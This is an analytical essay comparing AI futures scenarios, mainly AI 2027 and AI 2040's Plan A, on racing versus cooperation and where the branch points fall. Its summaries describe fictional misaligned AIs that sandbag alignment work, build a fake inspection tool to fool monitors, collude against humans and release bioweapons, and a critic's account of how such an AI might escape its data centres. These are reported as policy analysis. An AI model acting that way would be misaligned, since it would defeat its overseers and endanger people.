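Both worlds with wide access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with narrow access score 4 or 5. Cooperation predicts safety much less well, since the safest and least safe worlds share the lowest cooperation score. The authors chose these combinations, so the pattern reflects what they found coherent and worth discussing and is not evidence that open access causes accidents. They also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, to give policymakers problems to solve, and no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation.

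Safety in this table means that systems work as their makers intend, so a scenario can count as safe even if not everything goes well. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, for example, technology firms deploy capable, narrow systems across the economy, and the public turns against them because of lost jobs.

In 2026, GO-Science renamed the safety uncertainty "security", rewrote the scenarios and added the more hopeful "Augmented Growth". "Transformation Economy" combines strong security with weak cooperation, a combination also found in the first set. An outright arms race that pushes safety aside occurs only in "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and China is close behind the United States.

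### What happens when players choose

Whoever writes a scenario decides how every government in it behaves. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, people instead act as governments and AI companies and have to deal with opponents who make their own choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the source of the three kinds of race described earlier, draws on 43 sessions of the game over four years. The game's facilitators found that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile.

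This supports the usual pairing more than the written sets do. The evidence is modest, because the game's rules are built on an assumption about how dangerous hasty development is, and players risk nothing when they sign or break a treaty.

### How often the pairing breaks

Of the written sets, only MIRI's is divided mainly by race versus cooperation, and one of its four scenarios falls outside that division. In the British sets, cooperation is one of five or six uncertainties.

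| Set | Futures | What separates them | Who races | What counts as cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | 4 | Who restrains AI development, and how | Companies, or the American government against China | A shared power to halt AI, then a halt |
| Özcan and colleagues | 5, with two endings each | Speed of progress and concentration of development | Companies, and the American and Chinese governments | From shared safety research and bans on release to a licensing treaty |
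| Pavel and colleagues | 8 | How centralised development is, and whom it strengthens | The United States and its rivals, above all China | A worldwide halt after an accident |
| Government Office for Science, written in 2023 | 5 | Capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics | Technology firms and states | Countries working together on big issues generally |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 5 | Those five, with job losses treated separately | The United States and China, in Take-Off | Shared standards for governing AI |

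The word "cooperation" covers very different measures in these sets. In Diplomacy, the United States and China ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether or not the developer planned to release the model.

How often outcomes break the pairing of race with disaster and cooperation with safety depends on how the futures are sorted. Seventeen can be sorted if a low score for global cooperation counts as a race and futures with middling scores are left out. This excludes RAND's scenarios, which focus on national power, as well as Threat of Sabotage and the four endings of Plateau and Big AI.

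| Set | Futures sorted | Futures that break the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | 6 | Multipolar World, The Cognitive Revolution, Unstable Pause |
| British set of 2023 | 4 | AI Disrupts the Workforce, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
| British set of 2026 | 4 | Transformation Economy |

Six of the seventeen scenarios, about a third, are exceptions. Several teams, working with dozens of experts, found these exceptions plausible enough to write down. The share doesn't measure how likely exceptions are, because authors pick scenarios for contrast and none of these sets gives likelihoods.

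In five of the six exceptions, countries compete and AI stays more or less safe, or at least the disaster doesn't happen. Unstable Pause is the only one in which countries cooperate and safety fails. But only four of the seventeen futures are cooperative, so these sets offer little evidence about how cooperation goes wrong.

A defender of the pairing could reclassify two of the six, because the truce in Multipolar World is a form of cooperation and the pause in Unstable Pause ends when the two governments start competing again. The Cognitive Revolution is harder to reclassify. It has the same history as Loss of Control until early 2030, including the neglect of safety, and the endings differ because the AIs' goals turn out to be tolerable in The Cognitive Revolution.

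## What separates the two endings of AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a single story up to October 2027, when a committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be working against it. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it in the "race" ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, so the outcome depends on how two members vote. The contest with China continues in both endings, although the labels suggest that it stops in the second.

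### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain starts out 3 to 9 months ahead of its American competitors. It plans to build AI that speeds up AI research, so that each model helps build the next. In mid-2026 China's leader, who until then has distrusted software companies, begins merging the country's AI research into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent. China has only about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

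In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of finding better training methods. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, but Chinese spies already work inside the company. In February they use an insider's credentials to steal it, copying a file of about 2.5 terabytes in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

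The theft helps China only for a while, because OpenBrain soon builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer. By August, AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster. DeepCent is two months behind and has half of OpenBrain's computing power. China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. American officials sketch a treaty of their own but prefer to widen their lead over China.

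Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and every week they make a year's worth of ordinary progress in training methods. OpenBrain could check honesty in only a few technical areas, so its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 comes to treat the company's rules as obstacles and plans to make its successor loyal to it.

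OpenBrain has two main signs that something is wrong with Agent-4. When testers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests they had been using some of their ability to do that work badly. Probes that read patterns inside the model also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work. But the probes give false alarms, and no one has caught Agent-4 in an act of sabotage. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. Opponents answer that DeepCent is only two months behind. At Agent-4's speed, a two-month pause would give up about eight years of ordinary progress.

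In October a whistleblower passes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, demand a pause. The White House fears that the AI is out of control, and it also fears job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. *AI 2027* does not say how the committee's ten votes are split between the two sides, but Congress and the foreign governments have none. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

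### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November Agent-5 is working inside the company, where it builds a fake tool for inspecting AI models. The tool gives correct results in every test and always reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

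DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow him, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs may be misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

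In 2028 Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrible weapons. Both governments let AI run special industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

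In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms build-up. Their AIs propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as each side does swap its chips for new ones that run Consensus-1, but the new AI pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

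### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies of earlier versions of the model the same questions. The copies can't coordinate, so they contradict one another. From their answers, the researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how AI models function internally and had hidden its findings, which it planned to use on its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

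The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any substantial plotting. It is also much worse at research than Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government power over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share.

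In December China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a complete halt, a joint research project and an international regulator. Both countries have been working on technical ways to verify compliance. But neither wants to look weak, and each thinks the other might be able to cheat, so they sign no agreement.

By January 2028, hundreds of researchers have used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February and speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for its Chinese counterpart. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, are slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent. Safer-3 lays out three strategies for the President: hold back, race hard or make a deal. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose".

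Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4. Some researchers ask for more time to check it, since they would have no way of discovering a mistake later, but DeepCent is too close behind and OpenBrain continues. In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and the Americans who control it. They also draft a public peace treaty, again with a Consensus-1 to enforce it. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. By 2030 poverty has disappeared, a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, and a world government is obviously under American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up control of the AIs.

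### What the vote changes

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| DeepCent's position in late 2027 | Three months behind | Level with OpenBrain |
| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The President refuses | Talks produce nothing |
| Arrival of superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Treaty between the United States and China | 2029 | July 2028 |
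| Whose goals Consensus-1 serves | Those of two misaligned AIs | Those of the American project and DeepCent-2 |
| Result | Humanity dies in 2030 | People survive and prosper |

The two endings diverge at a vote inside one American project, which changes only how one company treats one model. On the day of the vote, DeepCent's progress, China's interest in a treaty, and the American government's reluctance to negotiate are the same in both endings.

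The slowdown is also short. It delays superintelligence by about four months, and within four months of the vote the President has openly chosen to race. The slowdown matches the case in the Alder and Birch example where Alder stops for tests while Birch carries on as before. OpenBrain's two-month lead is too short to cover the delay, so the government creates a new lead with other companies' chips. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams to reduce danger. Here a merger does support safety work, but it also supports the renewed race with China.

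The race ending also includes cooperation, with a formal treaty, international monitors and a verified exchange of chips. Monitors can confirm which AI runs on a chip, but no human can confirm what that AI, Consensus-1, is built to do. The treaty in the slowdown ending has the same design but a better result for people, because one of the two AIs negotiating it is loyal to its makers. Both endings would count as cooperative if they were sorted by whether rivals reach a verified agreement.

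The endings differ most in whether anyone learns the leading AI's goals before it gains power, and the vote matters because it gives researchers time to learn them. Whether they succeed depends partly on luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real Agent-4 would escape detection, and then there would be no memo and no vote. They also write that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in readable English, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the story more hopeful. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives up that advantage in March 2027, when it adopts a faster form of reasoning that people cannot read.

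Rivalry still explains much of what happens. The strongest argument for keeping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and the checks on Safer-4 are later cut short for the same reason. If OpenBrain had led by two years, the safety team would probably have won the debate in September. So the race explains the pressure on the committee, but not how it votes.

### Two branches built in different ways

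The race ending of AI 2027 follows what seemed most plausible to Kokotajlo and colleagues. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point, with the same problems, and looked for the path most likely to leave humans in control. The endings therefore do not show what would typically follow from each of the committee's two possible votes. Humans could still lose control after a vote to slow down, and AI 2027 does not estimate how often that would happen.

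Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and shows how people might "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They do not think anyone should aim for it, though they observe that many people, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. They warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that AI could advance through the stages of 2027 up to five times faster or slower than in the story. Their recommendations came later, in *AI 2040*, which Lawfare describes as a plan in which the United States and China are highly open with each other about AI research.

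### Does the slowdown ending need miracles?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that only the race ending is realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He praises the scenario as a whole and accepts that its authors did not mean this ending to be realistic, but he guesses that he finds it even less likely than they do.

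Harms's main objection is that Agent-4 is too passive. It is better than any human at hacking, it runs the company's cybersecurity, and it could have read *AI 2027* itself. He expects such a system to foresee that the committee might shut it down, escape its data centres in advance, and set up a mechanism that triggers if anyone turns it off. Several countries might then gladly host it in exchange for its help.

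In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that escaping would do Agent-4 more harm than good, because people would eventually notice and it was already winning their trust. When a reader raised a similar objection online, one of the scenario's authors added that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but much weaker at company politics, and that the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. The reader replied that the lock would need planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The author admitted that this was the best objection so far and that it might make the slowdown ending less likely. These answers show that the ending is possible but do little to show that it is probable, because the plan depends on hiding it from the system that protects the company's secrets.

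Harms also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. He argues that they are used to managing people and would ask for better oversight when they really need a different kind of mind. He expects that if one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, developers who wanted to go faster would move to other countries, so only a global moratorium would probably work. In the scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain loses its lead but recovers it through the merger.

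Harms's last technical worry is about Safer-1 and its successors. OpenBrain reads a model's reasoning, discards training methods that produce bad thoughts and tries again. Harms warns that selecting strongly for models that seem safe may produce models that only seem safe. OpenBrain avoids the most direct version of this mistake, which is to train a model's written thoughts to look good, but Harms thinks *AI 2027* should have flagged more clearly that the selection process carries the same danger.

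Harms still calls it urgent to slow down and find ways to work together, because he finds the race ending so believable. He objects that one company's short detour would not be enough.

### Is the leader's dominance an assumption?

In *My response to AI 2027*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) questions a premise that both endings share. He argues that the leading AI gains enormous power in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Even in the bad ending, the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a civilisation with those technologies would also have much better protection.

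He takes the biological attack as an example. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, sensors that tell people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Constant genetic monitoring would make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed. The defences need not be perfect, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

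Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers with strong AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it, and people could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one told them. He says these defences can work only if the dominant AI does not control all local security forces, cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to build defences.

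If Buterin is right, the race to produce one dominant AI is itself dangerous, because it removes the rivals that could resist if that AI turned out to be misaligned. The slowdown ending has the same weakness, since it puts half the world's AI computing power in one project. Buterin points out that even after a successful slowdown, humanity's survival depends on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned. He still thinks slowing down is good, and he calls his arguments speculative.

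Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay the next day as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative version of the story, he agreed that people could build more defensive technology if superintelligence took longer to arrive. He also challenged Buterin to write a scenario of his own.

Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to install the sensors and filters, but in the race ending the strongest American and Chinese AIs have merged by 2030 into Consensus-1, which has no rival. Consensus-1 has also captured governments and the media, so the third of Buterin's conditions has failed long before the attack. Better defences against disease would not save the people in this story unless some capable AI stayed independent. The disagreement is therefore about whether several strong AIs would exist at once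 and whether they would side with people or with one another. In *AI 2027* the only strong rival to Agent-5 is also misaligned and prefers to bargain with it.

### The endings that are missing

In *LessDoom*, a reply published the day after the scenario, Sergey broadly agrees with its timeline but objects to its pair of endings. He argues that if a document presents one ending in abundance and another in extinction, most people will ignore the disclaimers and read it as a policy recommendation. He thinks the scenario omits the main cost of an American slowdown, which is that Chinese companies become much more likely to win, and that anyone serious about a unilateral slowdown should describe that outcome too.

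The criticism is only partly fair. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does lose its entire lead, and the President has to take over much of an industry to win it back. But AI 2027 has no ending in which the takeover fails to restore the lead. A reader of Sergey's post replied that slowing down gives a rival room to slow down too, that China may not want to race, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it.

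The scenario's premises support the last of these points. DeepCent has less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain, and DeepCent-2 regards the Chinese population as an obstacle, so a Chinese victory would probably have led to much the same outcome as the race ending. People who worry less about misalignment most fear a victory that leaves China's government in charge of the world, but that would require DeepCent's AI to be aligned.

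AI 2027 also lacks an ending in which the United States accepts the treaty that China offers in November 2027. A review of the scenario in Inference Magazine finds it extremely unrealistic that the committee would be "jubilant" over a chance to beat China, or that a president would choose "We win, they lose" while a nuclear power threatened war. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that undermines deterrence, and that each would want to verify the other's capabilities and have its own verified. Harms, by contrast, expects leaders to be too complacent about the AI itself. Both could be right, since a president who was cautious about nuclear war and careless about misalignment might sign a treaty to prevent a war but still keep Agent-5 running.

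A race could also end well. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that most of the leading companies arguably aim for something like the race ending, but expect their AIs to be aligned from the start. In that version, the committee votes to continue, the warning signs turn out to be false alarms, and the United States wins with its AI under control. The four members who voted to slow down would look overcautious, even though they had the same evidence as in the ending where everyone dies.

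## Where do scenarios place the branch between racing and slowing?

*AI 2027* places the branch at a committee vote, when a misaligned AI already does much of OpenBrain's research and a rival is two months behind. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), places it at an earlier stage of AI development and gives the choice to an American president, who decides in 2029, about a year before AI can do all of a programmer's work. The paper recommends one of five plans, Plan A, and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it.

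### An election and five plans

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario and its supplements year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the main issue in the presidential election. The winner then has to choose between racing and slowing.

Plan D, "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), follows if the president leaves the companies alone. They automate their own research and devote a small share of their resources, at least 1 percent, to safety. AI speeds up research on AI software 5-fold in early 2030, 250-fold late that year and 10,000-fold in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. For what happens next, the team refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

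Under Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that the rules can slow the companies by no more than a few months, because the government will not let China win. In the story, the leading company pauses until its competitors close in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety and still outpace China. The rest of the story resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

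Plan B, "Fight China", lengthens the American lead by holding China back. The president merges the leading companies into one project, shares its AI with allies and treats countries that stay out as adversaries. The United States moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war. The team thinks this plan could gain more time than Plan C, but fears that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

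Plan S, "Shut it all down", is a worldwide moratorium, which China accepts. Governments track most existing chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, and they use them roughly twice as much because chips that once trained new models now run existing ones. Progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less.

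Plan A, "Verified Slowdown", starts similarly, with a deal with China and a count of the world's chips. Research resumes in 2030 under limits that the two governments share.

Washington and Beijing also negotiate in the short stories that accompany Plans B, C and D. Kokotajlo writes that the talks fail each time because the United States does not let China verify American compliance. The five plans therefore divide over whether a president will admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. Plans B and C may slow AI down, but neither involves cooperation with China.

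### How Plan A works

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both can audit.

Controlling new chips is the easy part, because few companies design them and few factories make them. The governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends inspectors to check.

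Existing chips take more work to track, though most are hard to hide because they sit in data centres as big as small cities that need the output of whole power plants. Companies that bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips must declare it. Within a year, governments account for everyone who holds more than 0.001 percent of the world total, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Sales records leave about 1 percent of chips untraced. Satellite images reveal half of those, and holders of the rest can claim cash and a legal amnesty if they come forward.

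Alexander gives the team's estimate that it could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that in the main text, each government is instead confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power. Either figure allows for a large number of hidden chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the total, the world has about 280 million, and 1.5 percent of that is about 4 million.

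Once the chips are in licensed sites, monitoring devices and on-site auditors show each side what the other is running. The devices would take a year or two to develop. Until they are ready, both countries pause all new training, and inspectors fit simpler devices that confirm the data centres are only running existing models. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and the cost of each new data centre would rise by no more than about 1 percent.

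Training restarts in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies still build and sell the models, but they publish almost all their research, though not customers' conversations with the models, so dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. Publication lets outsiders spot dangerous methods and hidden loyalties in a model, but it also helps anyone running a secret project. The team therefore wants progress to come from larger training runs, which a government can stop by switching off a data centre, rather than from better algorithms, which it cannot recall.

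In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the two countries stop building more capable models. The AIs work inside guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Safety at this stage depends on containment, since nobody has yet shown that the models are aligned. Billions of copies spend the next few years on alignment research. In 2040, once the overseers trust the AIs, governments give them control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

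The hidden chips limit how long this can take. The team calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. World computing power grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, and 4 million would then be less than 0.01 percent of it. But in the story, getting from the deal to superintelligence takes 11 years, which leaves little margin.

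On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader quotes an argument that a covert project isn't worth attempting because its chance of winning is under 10 percent. The reader replies that China might sign a deal and cheat anyway, because slowing America would benefit China even if the secret project failed. That benefit gives China as much reason to sign as to cheat, and the deal can survive the cheating as long as it stays small.

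Another danger is that the deal could collapse after several years. Kokotajlo says the race would then resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips and go faster than the original. The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose the machines added since signing it, and few people would die.

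### Why not shut everything down?

The team is more sympathetic to Plan S than its name suggests. Larsen and his co-authors write that it "might be better than Plan A", which led Hamamoto to correct his earlier description of it as the extreme option. Plan S is also simpler, which makes it harder for well-meaning regulators who lack expertise to get wrong.

They still prefer Plan A because they expect even a good shutdown deal to fail within about a decade. During a shutdown, alignment researchers can study only the models that already exist. If the deal broke down, the race would restart with little new knowledge of how to make AI safe. Under Plan A, researchers would have years with models as capable as top experts, and could use them as colleagues.

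Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably not solve alignment in ten years, but he finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times faster than people. A pause at today's level would give up those AI researchers.

The team acknowledges that its preference for Plan A therefore depends on how long a deal between the United States and China could last and how hard alignment is. Someone who expected a moratorium to last 50 years would have much less reason to choose Plan A. So would someone who doubted that AIs as clever as the best human hackers could be contained, because Plan A involves deliberately building them. In replies to an online critique, the team also concedes that Plan S is the only alternative that could plausibly be considered less alarming than Plan A as a tool of surveillance.

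### What odds does the team give?

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. The first three columns of figures below are his median estimates, assuming that a government attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the six co-authors gave for each plan happening. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
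|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The 3 to 15 percent that critics cite is the team's own figure. The 80,000 Hours summary gives 5 to 20 percent, but for the broader target of Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo soon changed his mind about the odds, and Lawfare interviewed him about why. All five people who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely, and Larsen puts it at 50 percent.

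Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Time alone does not explain some of the gaps in his table. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D but is 15 points safer, presumably because a company willing to pause at all would also put more into safety. The supplement assumes 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of computing for safety research under Plan A and 500,000 under Plan D. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, but most of that 200,000-fold difference comes from how much computing power the world has by then and how much of it goes to safety.

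The co-authors disagree widely about racing. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt), while their estimates for Plan A all fall between 70 and 81 percent. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at only about 20 percent, so by his estimates Plan A can hardly be safer on this measure, and the case for it has to rest on other benefits, such as a lower risk of war or dictatorship. Even supporters of Plan A accept a risk that would be intolerable in any other technology. Kokotajlo compares it to Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

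### Does the plan assume the politics it needs?

Alexander acknowledges that the writers chose to make America wise but required other countries to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them. The scenario can therefore show where Plan A might lead, but it gives no evidence that a president would choose it. Roetzer, a commentator quoted by SmarterX, finds the story of the 2028 election entirely plausible but doubts that Plan A is the viable option.

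A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement states the assumption more exactly. By 2028, American leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that any policy on AI is also a policy on China. Most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader expects a frightened government to take over the AI companies instead, since voters dislike them and the law already allows it. Plan B includes such a takeover, but the government does not then make a deal with China. The reader thinks the takeover and the deal would go together, because no government that believed in the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

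*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay published online after the scenario, objects that the plan's agreement is incomplete. The plan explains how governments would monitor each other's chips and how they could destroy them, but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on an AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

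In the discussion below the essay, its writer argues that a senior official in either capital would be trading a vague risk from AI for the definite risk that a rival could now cripple the economy. Radar shows when someone has launched a nuclear missile, but no instrument shows as clearly that a rival has started a dangerous training run, so the decision to destroy data centres would depend on experts who often disagree.

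The scenario's team replies that it debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better proposal. It also argues that even loose bargaining, with research in the open, would improve on the present. That is probably true, but governments could still refuse to sign such a plan because they want to know what they are agreeing to.

The essay also doubts that China would see any need for a deal. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The reply is that if China caught up, Washington would want a deal more, since whichever side is falling behind has more reason to ask for one. But falling behind also makes cheating more attractive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, described earlier, the weaker state pauses only when the danger is much greater than the stronger state would need. Plan A would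 also give China a smaller share of computing power and robots than the United States. Hamamoto reports 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China, and 45 percent for everyone else.

In the story, fees on computing power and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People abroad get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, a gap the team calls a concession to political reality. The payments depend on the economy growing by about 50 percent in one year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, considers that close to science fantasy and questions whether people would accept the loss of most jobs. If growth were much lower, the plan would lose part of what makes it popular in the story.

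thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people to know the plan only as a few sentences: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it, and expect rapid change anyway. Open research and the spread of AI to many companies are missing from that list, although the team relies on them to prevent a dictatorship. A politician could adopt the popular version and leave them out.

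The team has several answers to the charge that it wrote its own politics into Plan A. Kokotajlo quotes the saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and expects any real success to be improvised. When another critic, Séb Krier, complained that the plan fixes too much in advance, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argued the opposite. Alexander presents the scenario as a minimum standard against which voters can measure what politicians offer, and adds that a crisis rewards whoever has a plan ready. These are good reasons to write Plan A down, but they would hold even if it had almost no chance of being adopted.

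AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives a more substantial answer by changing the team's earlier order of events. It suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek a deal with China afterwards. This would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and to steal. One option is to require companies to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The first step would no longer need China's consent, but it would still need an American government willing to hold back its own companies.

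### Comparing the branch points

Other scenarios put the choice elsewhere, and some have no choice at all. The set by the Centre for Future Generations contains both kinds.

| Scenario | Date | What brings it on | Who decides | The leader's lead | Can the choice be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | October 2027 | A leaked memo about a misaligned AI | A committee of company leaders and officials | Two months | A slowdown, yes; a vote to continue, for about two months |
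| *AI 2040* | 2029 | An election about AI, with automated research close | The American president, and China under Plans A and S | A few months | Plan A, until about 2040; Plan D, until about 2031 |
| Arms Race (CFG) | July 2028 | A Chinese offer to pause military AI | The American government, which refuses | Insecure, because China steals American models | Yes; one ending has a limited pause later |
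| Take-off (CFG) | Early 2030 | No event; the AIs' goals turn out well or badly | Nobody | Too short, developers think, for a six-month delay | No |
| Barnett and Scher's four scenarios | No fixed date | Enough political will | Governments | About six months over China | A halt, yes; a race that ends in loss of control, no |

In *Take-off*, the same decisions lead to a good ending and a disastrous one, so it shows how much may depend on luck but not what a government should do. A branch point is well placed when someone could plausibly choose either way and what follows results from that choice. *AI 2040* meets this test better than *AI 2027*, whose slowdown ending also needs luck. But *AI 2040* needs a president wise enough to pick Plan A, which is a kind of luck too.

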